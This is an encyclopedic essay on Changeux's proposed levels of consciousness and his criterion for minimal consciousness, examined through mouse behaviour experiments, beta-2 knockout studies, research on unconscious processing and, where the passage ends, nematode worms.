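# Levels of consciousness in evolution and infancy, and the criterion for minimal consciousness

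## The four proposed levels of consciousness and where they came from

Theories of levels of consciousness rank it from simple awareness up to the ability to reflect on one's own mind. The French neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed four levels in his Ferrier Lecture to the Royal Society, given in 1998 and published in 2006: minimal consciousness, recursive consciousness, self-consciousness and reflective consciousness. He applied the same ordering to animal species and to the growing child. He placed rats and mice at the lowest level and monkeys and apes higher, with only humans fully reaching the top, some years after birth.

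An animal meets the criterion for minimal consciousness if it moves spontaneously, forms representations (internal states that stand for something in the world or the body and can guide behaviour), stores them in long-term memory, and uses them to approach or avoid things and to explore. Where this level begins matters to doctors as well as zoologists. *The Emergence of Human Consciousness* (Lagercrantz and Changeux, 2009) reported a proposal to treat the arrival of minimal consciousness as an ethical limit of human viability, before which doctors might withhold or withdraw intensive care from infants with severe brain damage.

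### Experience, access and wakefulness

People use the word "consciousness" for several things, and one can occur without the others. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as the taste of coffee or the ache of a tooth. Its usual description comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. On this description, a creature has phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like to be that creature.

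The philosopher Ned Block introduced the notion of access consciousness in 1995. According to the summary in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024), a person has access to a content when it is available for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action. Block distinguishes access from phenomenal consciousness with the example of someone deep in conversation who suddenly notices that a drill has been running outside for some time. Block thinks the person was phenomenally conscious of the drill all along, because they heard it, but gained access only on noticing it, and only then could mention it or shut the window. Other philosophers deny that experience can occur without access in this way.

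The distinction affects what can count as evidence. Researchers usually learn about another person's experience through access, because the person tells them. For that reason, according to *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, an article on pain in fish, phenomenal consciousness is most readily detectable in humans, and perhaps only in humans. Rats and newborns cannot report anything, so anyone who credits them with experience has to argue from markers, meaning behaviours or brain responses that accompany consciousness in adults.

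Sentience, in the broad sense, is the capacity for phenomenal experience, and many authors use the two terms interchangeably. Others reserve "sentience" for the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. An animal that saw colours but never felt pleasure, pain or anything like them would be sentient only in the broad sense.

Being awake is different from having experiences. Dreamers have experiences while asleep, and some patients with brain damage open their eyes but show no sign of being aware of anything. Zeman's (2001) review for neurologists, *Consciousness*, distinguishes consciousness as the waking state, as experience and as mind. Lagercrantz and Changeux similarly separate states of consciousness (wakefulness, sleep, coma, anaesthesia) from the content of experience. On their account, the brain stem and other structures beneath the cortex control the state, while the content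 depends on a network that spans the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. The pathways that control the state also form earlier in development, so a preterm infant could be awake but have little or no conscious content.

### The four levels as Changeux stated them

Changeux published the lecture as *The Molecular Biology of Consciousness Investigated with Genetically Modified Mice*. In 2024 Farisco and colleagues repeated its four levels almost word for word, in a paper on whether machines could be conscious.

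| Level | What the organism can do | Animals named | Human age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal consciousness | Moves spontaneously; forms representations, for instance from sight and hearing; stores them in long-term memory; uses them to approach, avoid and explore | "Simple organisms", such as rats or mice | Preterm infants of about 25–30 weeks |
| Recursive consciousness | Holds several representations in memory at once and relates them to one another; uses objects for their function; points things out; imitates; shares attention with others | Vervet monkeys, possibly some birds | Newborns in the lecture; later versions differ |
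| Self-consciousness | Recognises itself in a mirror; follows a single arbitrary rule; tells self from other; has working memory, memory for past episodes and some basic language | Chimpanzees, to some extent | End of the second year |
| Reflective consciousness | Thinks about its own mental states and those of others, and reports them | None besides humans | From about 3–5 years |

The ages in weeks are gestational ages, which doctors count from the mother's last menstrual period; a full-term birth comes at about 40 weeks. Infants with recursive consciousness use proto-declarative pointing, which means they point at something, such as a dog, to share their interest in it rather than to ask for it. They also use social referencing, checking a caregiver's face to find out whether something new is safe. Reflective consciousness brings with it a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs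 and wishes to other people.

Some entries in the table are less certain than they look. "Simple organisms" is an odd description of rats and mice, which are mammals with a cortex. The list of abilities doesn't mention a cortex or a backbone, so much simpler animals might also qualify, depending on how demanding each clause is. The age range for reflective consciousness, the highest level, is also uncertain. This level includes theory of mind and develops from three to five years. But *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* (Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag, 2020) states that theory of mind develops during the second year of life, when the child should only just be reaching self-consciousness on this scale.

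The healthy newborn's place in the scheme has changed the most, and it differs in each version. In the lecture, Changeux placed newborns at the recursive stage and cited their ability to imitate. Three years later, he and Lagercrantz described the newborn as having "basic or minimal consciousness", and gave the preterm infant only a lower level of minimal consciousness, analogous to that of a rat or mouse. Farisco and colleagues left out both the imitation and the claim about the recursive stage, but kept the rest of the description of the newborn under the heading of recursive consciousness, including the remark that the newborn processes mental representations, for example of a pacifier. Lagercrantz and Changeux had written that two-month-olds can remember a pacifier that has disappeared, but that newborns retain visual objects for only a few seconds.

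### What Changeux combined

For the comparison across species, Changeux drew on *Intentional relations and social understanding*, by the psychologists Barresi and Moore (1996). It describes four levels at which animals represent "intentional relations", meaning activities directed at an object, such as looking at a fruit or wanting it. An animal gets one kind of information about its own wanting from the inside, and another kind about a neighbour's wanting by watching the neighbour. At the lowest level it never combines the two. At the intermediate levels it does, so it can represent its own wanting and the neighbour's as the same sort of thing. The highest level adds relations to purely mental objects, such as a belief about something that is not there, and requires more imagination.

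Barresi and Moore placed most animals at the lowest level and, among non-human species, only the great apes at the intermediate levels. Only humans reach the highest level, and children pass through three stages that correspond to the upper three. Changeux's scheme clearly resembles this one but differs in two ways. He moved vervet monkeys up to his recursive level, whereas Barresi and Moore kept all monkeys at the lowest. He also turned a ranking of social understanding into a ranking of consciousness, which is a large step because an animal might feel pain without understanding anything about what other animals want. When Barresi and Moore's framework appeared, Prince (1996) objected in a commentary that they had assumed the sequence across species and the sequence in children to be equivalent.

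The names of the levels come from the developmental psychologist Philip Zelazo, who studied how children gain control over their own behaviour. His chapter *The development of consciousness* (2007), in a handbook he edited with Morris Moscovitch and Evan Thompson, sets out a Levels of Consciousness model for the first five years of life. Zelazo criticised earlier discussions for treating consciousness as too undifferentiated. In his model, babies are born with minimal consciousness, reach recursive consciousness towards the end of the first year and self-consciousness towards the end of the second, and then pass through two grades of reflective consciousness at about three and four. Changeux's lecture placed newborns at the recursive stage, most of a year earlier than Zelazo's model does.

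Zelazo's levels also differ from Changeux's in that they describe how far a person has reflected on a particular thing, so the same child can be conscious of one thing at a high level and of another at a low one. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sticking to the Rules* gives the example of three-year-olds, who can consciously follow one rule for handling a set of objects and then learn a second rule for the same objects, but do not reflect on the two together. By four, children begin to form a higher rule that lets them choose between the two as the situation requires. Changeux turned these degrees of reflection into ranks for whole organisms, and an organism's rank does not change from moment to moment.

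Hugo Lagercrantz, a Swedish specialist in newborn care, supplied the earliest human stages. He studies what the senses and brain can do around birth, and he described the brain of a preterm infant at 25–30 weeks as "analogous (though not identical)" to that of a newborn rat or mouse. According to Farisco and colleagues, infants of that age may process touch and pain in the sensory cortex. The comparison with rodents needs care because the abilities that define minimal consciousness are those of adult rats and mice. Newborn pups have closed eyes and ears and cannot yet explore as adults do.

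Changeux also cited the developmental psychologist Rochat (2003) for the claim that newborns react differently to their own touch and to someone else's. *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life* traced self-awareness from birth to about four or five years and divided it into five levels, whereas Changeux has self-consciousness arrive in one step at the end of the second year.

### Earlier orderings

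George Romanes, a younger friend of Charles Darwin, had already compared animals with infants in *Mental Evolution in Animals* (1883). A large diagram in the book ranked mental faculties in the order he thought they had evolved. One column listed the groups of animals that had reached each rank, and another gave the age at which a human infant reaches it. He placed birds level with an eight-month-old child, and apes and dogs level with a fifteen-month-old. Later psychologists criticised Romanes for relying heavily on anecdotes about clever animals, but Changeux's scheme has recognisably the same layout as his diagram.

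Romanes ranked intellect and emotion, and assumed that consciousness grew with them. This was natural at the time, since writers treated thought and consciousness as more or less the same domain for most of the two centuries after Leibniz, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An animal that thought more was then, almost by definition, more conscious. This no longer follows once phenomenal and access consciousness are separate notions, so a modern ordering needs a further reason to treat cleverer animals as more conscious.

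The physiologist Wilhelm Preyer, who worked in Germany, came to the idea of gradual consciousness by studying child development. In *The Mind of the Child* (1882), he recorded his son's first three years, daily for much of that time. He concluded that a sense of self does not appear all at once, and he wrote of "grades of consciousness". Preyer's grades are stages in the development of one individual, and he could watch the same child pass from one to the next. Romanes had to infer the order from living species, because nobody can watch a lineage of animals in that way.

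A century later the American biologist Gerald Edelman proposed a simpler division, into primary and higher-order consciousness. An animal with primary consciousness is aware of things in the present as a connected scene, but has no concept of itself as an individual with a past and a future. Higher-order consciousness adds that concept, and in its developed form depends on language. Edelman thought primary consciousness arose with new two-way connections in the brain that linked an animal's current perceptions to memories of what had been good or bad for it. Primary consciousness, which Edelman did not subdivide, covers most of what Changeux calls minimal consciousness and probably a good part of the recursive level.

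### The global neuronal workspace

The four levels are based on the global neuronal workspace, a theory of how the brain makes any content conscious. The psychologist Bernard Baars had compared consciousness to a theatre, where the whole audience sees at once whatever is on the lit stage. In the ALIUS Bulletin interview *Consciousness from molecular to social scales*, Changeux recalled that after reading Baars he set out to find neural and molecular mechanisms that could do this. In the theory he developed with Stanislas Dehaene and others, separate processors handle perception, movement, attention, evaluation and long-term memory, each working mostly without consciousness. Certain neurons with long fibres link these processors. In *Climbing Brain Levels of Organisation from Genes to Consciousness*, Changeux (2017) describes these neurons as especially dense in the prefrontal, temporoparietal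 and cingulate regions of the cortex. When a sight or sound gains access to this network, activity in some of its neurons surges and sustains itself, which Changeux calls ignition, while the network's other neurons fall silent. The long fibres then broadcast the content across the brain, so that the person can remember it, reason with it and report it. Experimenters look for ignition by flashing a picture and masking it with another, so that people sometimes see the first picture and sometimes miss it. Brain activity is similar in both cases until about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the first picture appears, and then diverges sharply.

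Lagercrantz and Changeux use the theory to look for the beginnings of consciousness in infants. They treat activity in the workspace circuits as an objective sign that a content has become conscious, and ask when those circuits are ready to work. The theory is mainly about access, and researchers dispute whether broadcast contents are always experienced. It distinguishes only between contents that the network broadcasts and contents that it does not, so it does not yield four levels by itself. The levels above minimal consciousness come from comparing what animals and children can do.

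### Different meanings of "minimal consciousness"

Researchers have often named levels of consciousness without reference to one another, and "minimal consciousness" now has at least four uses. The clinical use is the easiest to set aside, because it concerns what remains of an injured person's consciousness and has no bearing on where consciousness begins in evolution or infancy. Neurologists say that a patient with severe brain damage is in a "minimally conscious state" if the patient shows slight but definite signs of awareness, such as sometimes following a simple command. According to *Minimally Conscious States*, a panel of clinicians known as the Aspen workgroup recommended the term in 1997, after other groups had tried names such as "minimally responsive state". The panel wanted to distinguish these patients from those in a vegetative state, who may have a different prognosis and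 need different treatment.

Zelazo's minimal consciousness is the awareness of a baby who sees or feels something without reflecting on it. The baby lives in the present and has no concept of itself as the one seeing. *Reintroducing Consciousness in Psychopathology* equates this level with what the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre called non-reflexive consciousness, in which a person acts without thinking about the action. Adults have it too, whenever they are absorbed in what they are doing. Lagercrantz and Changeux borrow from this description when they call the newborn "unreflective, present oriented".

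Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study the evolution of learning, use "minimal consciousness" to mean bare sentience, so an animal is minimally conscious if it feels anything at all. They propose that a form of open-ended learning, which they call unlimited associative learning, is the sign that minimal consciousness has evolved in a group of animals. This sign does not apply to individual development. According to *Consciousness: its goals, its functions and the emergence of a new category of selection*, an article that defends the proposal, babies already feel hunger at birth, before they can show this kind of learning, which needs memories that build up over time. Changeux's criterion includes long-term memory, so on a strict reading it would exclude a baby who felt hunger but had not yet stored any representation, even though Ginsburg and Jablonka would count that baby as minimally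 conscious.

It is harder to tell whether Changeux's own level involves experience. Farisco and colleagues write that the preterm infant would perceive pain and would "thus" show signs of minimal consciousness, which suggests that a creature at this level feels something. But in the same paper they allow that existing AI systems may reach minimal consciousness, although they also hold that such systems appear unable at present to reproduce phenomenal consciousness. If a machine can reach the level without experience, the level consists of abilities alone. The wording of the criterion fits this second reading better, since it lists only abilities.

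## What the minimal-consciousness criterion requires

Each of the five clauses in Changeux's criterion can be read loosely or strictly. If "representation" is read loosely, a retina forms one whenever it responds to light, and almost any animal with eyes passes. Changeux gives mice as an example of minimal consciousness, and the tests that researchers run on them give a better idea of what the clauses require in practice.

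### The five clauses in a mouse

Spontaneous motor activity is movement whose timing isn't set by an outside event. A reflex, by contrast, follows its trigger after a short, regular delay and takes much the same form each time, as when the pupil narrows in bright light. To measure spontaneous movement, researchers film a mouse in an unchanging cage or arena. A normal mouse gets up, walks, stops and starts again without any prompt. A mouse that moved only when someone touched or startled it would not meet this requirement. Mice that cannot make the neurotransmitter dopamine come close to failing it. They hardly move, and they starve with food in reach unless researchers give them a drug that their brains convert into dopamine.

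Changeux has a theoretical reason to care about spontaneity. In the ALIUS Bulletin interview *Consciousness*, he listed spontaneous activity among the basic components of the global neuronal workspace, along with long-range cortical neurons and dopamine reward. But spontaneous bodily movement is only weak evidence of that kind of brain activity, because the heart beats without outside prompting even during dreamless sleep.

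A mouse forms a representation if some state inside it stands for a thing in the world, beyond the stimulation arriving at that moment. In the water maze, a standard test, a mouse learns over several trials to find a platform hidden just below the surface of a pool of cloudy water. Researchers then release it from a new starting point. A mouse that has learned only a series of turns will go wrong, but one that represents the platform's position relative to landmarks in the room will swim more or less straight there. Researchers have to check the mouse's eyesight and strength first, because a blind or weak mouse can fail for reasons unrelated to representation.

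Neuroscientists sometimes use a much looser test. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to use the firing of neurons in a mouse's cortex to identify which picture or sound the animal is receiving. Success would show that the neurons carry information about the stimulus, but signals from the retina carry it too. Perceptual mistakes can be better evidence, and Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019) include susceptibility to illusions among their signs of consciousness in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*. An animal that responds to an illusory edge must be interpreting its input, since the input contains no edge.

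The third clause requires long-term memory, which lasts for hours, days or longer. A stored representation can be hard to tell from a changed reflex. If a researcher repeatedly touches a sea slug's siphon, the slug withdraws its gill less and less, and after enough sessions the change can last for weeks. A weaker connection in the pathway for that one response would explain the change without a stored representation. An animal can use a stored representation in new ways. In the water maze, researchers remove the hidden platform a day after training and watch where the mouse searches. A mouse that remembers spends most of its time where the platform used to be. Mice with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, tend to fail the test by searching every part of the pool equally, although they can still learn to swim to a platform they can see.

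Approach and avoidance satisfy the fourth clause only if a stored representation guides them. In the elevated plus maze, a raised cross with two walled arms and two open ones, mice mostly avoid the open arms, but they do so on their first visit, before they have stored anything about the maze. In a better test, researchers train a mouse to press a lever for a particular food. They then make the food less desirable, either by letting the mouse eat its fill or by making it ill after eating, and return the mouse to the lever with no food on offer. If it presses less from the start, it must be drawing on a memory of what the lever brings and what that food is now worth. If it presses as before, the pressing is a habit.

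Pennartz and colleagues count an action as goal-directed only if the animal passes both this test and another. In the other test, food starts to arrive whether or not the animal acts, and the animal has to notice this and stop acting. Long training turns many actions into habits in both mice and people, so the same mouse can pass with one action and fail with another.

Exploration is harder to separate from mere locomotion, because the mouse moves about in both. Distance travelled is a poor measure, since a mouse that runs laps along the wall covers more ground than one that keeps stopping to look around, but probably learns less. Exploring means gathering information, so better evidence is whether inspecting a place changes what the mouse does next. A mouse would fail this clause if it behaved the same way whether or not it had looked.

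### Two stricter requirements

In the same lecture Changeux named two "fundamentals" of consciousness, which he expected higher animals, from birds to humans, to share. One is access to several states of vigilance, such as wakefulness, sleep and general anaesthesia. The other is global integration, in which the brain combines several senses and cognitive functions, making the animal's behaviour flexible.

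An organism, or even a machine, could meet the five clauses without a sleep-like state or a map that serves more than one purpose. Some robot vacuum cleaners start on a timer, map a flat, keep the map, avoid the stairs and seek out rooms they have not yet covered, which meets a loose version of all five clauses. But a vacuum cleaner can only be switched off. It has nothing like sleep, in which the brain stays active while the sleeper loses touch with the surroundings. It also uses its map only for cleaning.

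Researchers measure vigilance in a mouse by recording the electrical activity of its brain and neck muscles. In deep sleep the cortex produces large, slow waves, while in REM sleep its activity looks almost like that of wakefulness and the muscles go slack. If the vigilance fundamental required only a sleep-like state, it would exclude few animals, since even worms and jellyfish have one. It would be much stricter if the change of state had to alter what a whole brain can process, as anaesthesia does in humans.

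Most of the extra strictness comes from integration. A mouse could meet the five clauses with separate systems, one that uses remembered smells to find food and another that uses remembered places to find shelter. Integration requires the two systems to influence each other, so that the smell of a predator near the food changes the route home. To test this, researchers make an animal's wants compete or change the rules partway through. Chabout, Cressant and colleagues (2013), in *Making choice between competing rewards in uncertain vs. safe social environment*, changed how much mice wanted food, company and novelty to see how they ranked the three. A mouse that followed the same routine regardless of its needs would fail.

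Changeux presented the fundamentals as building blocks of consciousness and did not add them to the list of clauses, so it is unclear whether he would call an animal minimally conscious if it met the five clauses but integrated very little. His own experiments were mostly about the second fundamental.

### Mice without the beta-2 subunit

Nicotinic receptors are proteins on the surface of neurons that respond to the neurotransmitter acetylcholine and to nicotine. Each receptor has five subunits, which come in several kinds. Researchers bred "knockout" mice without the gene for one kind, called beta-2, so these mice have no receptors containing that subunit anywhere in the body at any age. The mice were hyperactive in an open arena and, in some respects, unusually rigid in their behaviour.

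Maubourguet, Lesne and colleagues, including Changeux, give the most detailed account of this hyperactivity in *Behavioral Sequence Analysis Reveals a Novel Role for ß2* Nicotinic Receptors* (2008). They filmed 32 normal mice and 33 knockouts for half an hour each in a round arena one metre across. The knockouts travelled about 35 metres further than the normal mice, or about 1.25 times as far, because they spent less time nearly still, not because they ran faster. When the researchers removed 30% of the stops from a computer simulation of normal mice, the simulated mice moved around the arena much as the knockouts did.

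Maubourguet and colleagues then looked at what the mice did during stops near the wall, in a smaller group of 14 normal mice and 11 knockouts. Whoever classified the stops could not see how long each lasted or where the mouse went afterwards. The knockouts reared up and sniffed roughly as often as normal mice, and they groomed more. But they did less scanning, in which a mouse rears and then sweeps its head around.

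Scanning also no longer affected where the mice went. The centre of an arena is exposed, so mice feel safer by the wall. The table shows how often a mouse that had stopped near the wall headed into the centre when it next moved.

| Situation | Normal mice | Knockout mice |
|---|---|---|
| After a stop near the wall, overall | 36% | 48% |
| After scanning during the stop | 61% | No increase |
| After a recent trip to the centre | 24% | A similar decrease |

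A normal mouse is much more willing to cross open ground after looking around, perhaps because it has seen no danger. A knockout mouse crosses just as readily without looking. This is close to the failure described for the fifth clause, but it involves only one kind of inspection in one setting. The knockouts still took account of where they had just been, so some information about the recent past guided them.

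The knockouts kept other abilities. Maubourguet and colleagues describe the knockouts' memory as unimpaired and their anxiety as similar to that of normal mice. In an experiment published in 1995, knockouts did better than normal mice at remembering to avoid a chamber where they had received a shock. According to Serreau, Chabout and colleagues (2011), the knockouts show deficits in cognitive and social tasks only when they have to make flexible choices.

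The later study *Early Signs of Pathological Cognitive Aging in Mice Lacking High-Affinity Nicotinic Receptors* (2016) complicates this picture. Researchers filmed mice for an hour in a small rectangular arena. Normal mice slow down over such a session as the arena becomes familiar, but the knockout mice, which lacked the receptors, did not slow down as expected. They may have failed to store a representation of the arena, or they may have stored one and kept running anyway. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first 15 minutes, but with so few animals the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

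The experiment that seems to have mattered most to Changeux restored the missing subunit in knockout mice. In 2005 a team that included him injected a virus carrying the beta-2 gene into the ventral tegmental area, a small midbrain region that supplies dopamine to much of the forebrain. The mice's slow, exploratory movement returned to normal levels, while their fast movement across the arena did not change. The injection also restored dopamine release in response to nicotine, and the mice would again work for doses of the drug.

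Restoring the subunit in the prefrontal cortex corrects other deficits. *A new framework for nicotinic receptor-targeted therapeutic strategies*, a 2026 review, describes two such experiments. In one, restoring the subunit corrected the knockouts' poor performance in an attention test in which the animal must respond to brief signals. In the other, it brought their unusually high level of social contact back to normal.

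### Whether the mouse experiments bear on consciousness

The mice interest Changeux because he regards slow exploration as behaviour that depends on the kind of integration the workspace provides, and fast movement as closer to automatic navigation. If the loss of one protein impairs slow exploration but leaves fast movement mostly intact, researchers can begin to connect a molecule with a conscious process. In the ALIUS Bulletin interview he said that he dislikes the phrase "neural correlates" of consciousness and prefers "neuro-molecular mechanisms". A knockout followed by a rescue suits that preference because it shows that the receptor causes a difference in behaviour and does not merely accompany it.

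The knockout experiments are good causal evidence that beta-2 receptors help a mouse explore well, but they do not show that a mouse without them has less experience, or different experience. A knockout mouse still moves spontaneously, finds its way around, remembers, avoids danger and explores to some degree. It therefore meets all five clauses, though less convincingly than a normal mouse, and is minimally conscious by Changeux's criterion.

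The rescue also has a simpler explanation. The ventral tegmental area is best known for its part in reward, and the same injection made nicotine rewarding again. Perhaps the knockouts scanned less because they found novelty less rewarding, and restoring the receptors reversed this. Chabout and colleagues link the subunit to the way mice rank rewards, which fits this reading. A change in what an animal wants can greatly change its behaviour without affecting whether it is conscious.

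Evidence on the other fundamental, vigilance, is weaker still. In 2004, Changeux and several sleep researchers found that the knockouts had longer REM episodes and fewer brief awakenings during non-REM sleep, but still had every sleep and waking state. In *Carbachol and Nicotine in Prefrontal Cortex Have Differential Effects on Sleep-Wake States* (2020), researchers delivered carbachol and nicotine directly to the prefrontal cortex of animals. Carbachol, which activates both nicotinic receptors and a second family of acetylcholine receptors, promoted wakefulness, but nicotine did not.

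The closest link to states of consciousness comes from recordings of neurons in the mouse prefrontal cortex. Their activity rises and falls together in slow waves, each lasting more than ten seconds. Light anaesthesia disrupts this synchrony, and beta-2 receptors help to generate the waves. The finding would be stronger evidence if awake knockout mice behaved as though lightly anaesthetised, but they run around more than normal mice do.

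Gibbons and colleagues have designed a more direct test of whether the workspace theory holds in mice. They will use light to switch off parts of the prefrontal cortex while a mouse sees or hears something, and check whether areas further back in the brain still carry information about the stimulus. The workspace theory predicts that this information will degrade. Integrated information theory, a rival that places the basis of experience mainly in the back of the cortex, predicts that it will persist. An earlier project ran related tests on 250 people, without switching off any brain areas, and its results did not clearly favor either theory. The prefrontal cortex represented only part of what people were seeing, which counted against the workspace theory, but the project found some support for the long-distance connections that theory predicts.

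Even a clear result in mice would not show whether the animals consciously perceive the stimuli. Gibbons and colleagues assume that they do, because the stimuli are strong and last a long time, and no other stimuli compete with them. They cite earlier evidence for this assumption. If mice do perceive the stimuli consciously, the experiment could show where in the animal this happens.

### Koch's delay test

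The neuroscientist Christof Koch, one of the researchers behind that protocol, proposed his own behavioural test in *The Quest for Consciousness* (2004). The tester makes the animal wait a few seconds after a stimulus before responding. Reflexes and well-drilled routines work on what is present, so they should fail after a delay. If the animal still responds correctly, it has held the information in some temporary store, which Koch took as a practical sign of consciousness.

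The idea builds on experiments in conditioning. If a tone overlaps with a puff of air to the eye, people learn to blink at the tone, and patients with severe amnesia learn this about as well as healthy people. Amnesic patients do badly when a silent gap of about a second separates the tone from the puff. In a 1998 study, healthy volunteers learned the version with the gap only if they had noticed that the tone predicted the puff. Koch and others adapted the method to mice, using a tone and a mild shock. A distracting light disrupted learning only when there was a gap, which suggests that mice also need attention to link events separated in time.

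Changeux thought the delay test insufficient, and his second fundamental explains why. An animal can retain one item across a delay without combining it with anything else it perceives, remembers or wants. On the workspace theory, conscious processing requires the network to broadcast content as well as sustain activity. A pure delay test could easily miss the deficit in beta-2 knockouts, whose memory seems largely intact but whose flexible choices seem impaired.

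Another problem with relying on delays is that they may not guarantee awareness even in humans. Some experiments suggest that people can retain a pattern they report not having seen, and answer questions about it a few seconds later with better than chance accuracy. The effects are small, and researchers dispute whether the participants really saw nothing.

### Perception and learning without awareness

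None of the clauses can be strictly necessary for experience, at least in an individual at a given moment. Patients with locked-in syndrome are almost completely paralysed, yet doctors recognise them as conscious. People with profound amnesia see, hear and suffer although they form very few new memories of events. In *Identifying Consciousness in Other Creatures* (2024), Heredia Cedillo, Lambert and Morsella imagine a creature that lives for only a few seconds and is conscious throughout. It would have no time to form a long-term memory, but its experience would be as hard to explain as anyone's. Changeux could reply that his clauses describe what a kind of animal can normally do. That reply is harder to make for preterm infants, because the criterion is then used to decide which individuals are conscious while their brains are still forming.

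The more damaging objection is that the clauses might not be sufficient for consciousness. Healthy adults can detect, respond to and learn from things without being aware of doing so. Heredia Cedillo and colleagues point out that some of this processing is sophisticated, including much of how people assemble grammatical sentences. If each ability on Changeux's list can operate without consciousness in humans, the same ability in a mouse does not prove that the mouse is conscious.

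The objection is stronger against some clauses than others. It is easiest to make against spontaneous movement, since people sometimes sleepwalk and remember nothing of it. Masking experiments support the objection to the clause on forming representations. Researchers mask a number so that participants do not see it, then show a second number that they do see. Participants judge more quickly whether the second number is larger or smaller than five if the hidden number would have called for the same answer. Many laboratories have found effects of this kind. The brain must have identified the hidden number, or at least linked it to a response, so an internal state can represent something without anyone experiencing it.

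These effects usually fade within a second, so amnesia gives better evidence about long-term memory. The patient Henry Molaison, who lost most of his ability to form new memories after brain surgery in 1953, learned to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having done it before. Later studies found similar learning of skills in other amnesic patients. People can therefore store and use what they have learned without consciously remembering it. But Molaison was awake and could see the star, so his case does not show that people can learn without any experience. He may also have stored only a skill, with no representation of the star or the task, in which case he would not have met the third clause as read here.

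Blindsight is the best-known evidence on approach and avoidance. People with damage to the primary visual cortex may report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. When a researcher persuades them to guess, some can point to a light there or say which way it is moving far more often than chance would allow. Some sceptics think these patients have faint experiences that they are reluctant to call seeing. If the usual interpretation is right, information that a person does not experience can guide a movement towards its target. But the target is in front of the person at the time, so blindsight does not show that a stored representation can guide movement without being experienced.

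The objection is weakest for exploration. Blindsight patients generally have to be prompted to use visual information they are not aware of. A thirsty patient does not reach for a glass of water in the blind area unless someone suggests that something might be there. No comparable body of evidence shows people exploring an unfamiliar place without awareness, deciding where to look next and returning later to what they found. Sleepwalkers sometimes find their way around, but mostly in their own homes.

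### The case for taking the clauses together

This difference supports the best reply on Changeux's behalf, which is that the clauses together may indicate minimal consciousness even though no single clause does. Heredia Cedillo and colleagues note that when actions are dissociated from consciousness, as in some neurological disorders, they can be quite complex but look impulsive or out of place. In anarchic hand syndrome, a patient's hand makes purposeful movements the patient does not intend, and may even use tools. Such actions lack the influence of everything else the person knows and wants. By contrast, a swimmer holding her breath under water feels both the urge to breathe and the reason not to, and both affect what she does.

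Pennartz and colleagues have worked out a version of this approach for animals. They propose six indicators:

- goal-directed behaviour and learning that relies on a model of the world
- brain structures able to combine the senses
- performance in perceptual tests, including signs that an animal can judge its own certainty
- memory for particular events
- susceptibility to illusions and to images that flip between two interpretations
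- certain kinds of behaviour in space

No single indicator is decisive. Researchers look at how well the indicators agree and combine the scores into a graded judgement, much as doctors add up scores for eye, speech and movement responses on the Glasgow Coma Scale. An animal with a low score might still be conscious.

Changeux's list is less suited to this approach because its five clauses are all behavioural, or close to it, and they overlap. Agreement between indicators is most informative when they could easily have disagreed, as brain anatomy and responses to illusions could. An animal that uses a stored representation to avoid something must already have formed and stored it, so meeting the fourth clause entails meeting the second and third. An animal that meets all five clauses therefore provides perhaps two or three independent pieces of evidence.

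The strength of the set also depends on how its parts are connected. An animal that formed representations in one system, stored them in another and explored using a third could satisfy each clause separately while resembling a collection of human unconscious processes. The reply is much stronger if the animal has to use the same representation to satisfy every clause. A mouse passes this version if it comes across a platform while exploring, remembers it the next day, and heads for it from a new direction when it wants to get out of the water. Changeux's wording allows this reading, since the animal stores its representations and then uses "them" to approach, avoid and explore, and his second fundamental nearly requires it.

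A normal mouse does well on that reading, and its cortex, thalamus and sleep are enough like ours to make the comparison with humans reasonable. But the comparison starts from humans, the only species that can report its experience. The same behaviour is weaker evidence in animals whose brains are built differently, because nobody knows whether the human link between integration and awareness holds for them.

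## Whether worms, jellyfish and flies meet the criterion

A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, although Changeux called rats and mice "simple organisms". The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 in its whole body. Biologists published a map of the connections between them in 1986. They can now kill or silence single neurons and watch much of the nervous system at work under a microscope, so they can often identify the cells that do what each clause of the criterion requires.

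### The nematode worm

The worm moves spontaneously. On a bare, uniform plate it crawls forwards, stops, backs up and sets off in a new direction, and nothing outside it sets the timing. In 2015 Saul Kato, Manuel Zimmer and colleagues held worms still, kept their surroundings constant and recorded from about a hundred neurons in the head. The neurons kept cycling through the activity patterns that accompany crawling, reversing and turning in a freely moving worm.

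Worms also form long-term memories, which is more surprising in so small an animal. In 2010 Amanda Kauffman, Coleen Murphy and colleagues gave hungry worms food together with the smell of butanone, which worms normally find only mildly attractive. After one pairing the worms were more strongly attracted to butanone, but the effect disappeared within about two hours. After seven pairings with breaks between them, the stronger attraction was still present 16 hours later, in an animal that lives two or three weeks. This longer memory depends on new proteins and on a gene regulator called CREB, as long-term memory does in mice and flies.

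Memories formed early in life last even longer. In 2016 Xin Jin, Navin Pokala and Cornelia Bargmann exposed newly hatched worms to bacteria that make them ill. These worms still avoided the smell of the bacteria as adults, whereas worms first exposed as adults soon forgot. One group of neurons was necessary for forming the early memory and a different group for acting on it later. This is harder to explain by a weaker connection in one reflex pathway, which can explain why the sea slug's gill response fades.

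It is harder to say whether the worm stores a representation, and most of the other verdicts depend on this. It plainly does in the loose sense of "representation", which even a retina satisfies. In the strict sense, the worm would have to use a memory flexibly and when what it remembers is absent, as a mouse does with the hidden platform.

The worm's memory for salt falls between the two. Hirofumi Kunitomo, Yuichi Iino and colleagues showed in 2013 that worms head for the salt concentration at which they last had food. Two worms that start at the same point on a salt gradient crawl in opposite directions if one was fed at a higher concentration and the other at a lower one. Worms that starved at a given concentration later avoid it. Something inside each worm therefore represents a past concentration and whether food came with it. But a thermostat's setting also represents a temperature,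 and the worm, like the thermostat, may use its stored value only to compare it with what it is sensing now.

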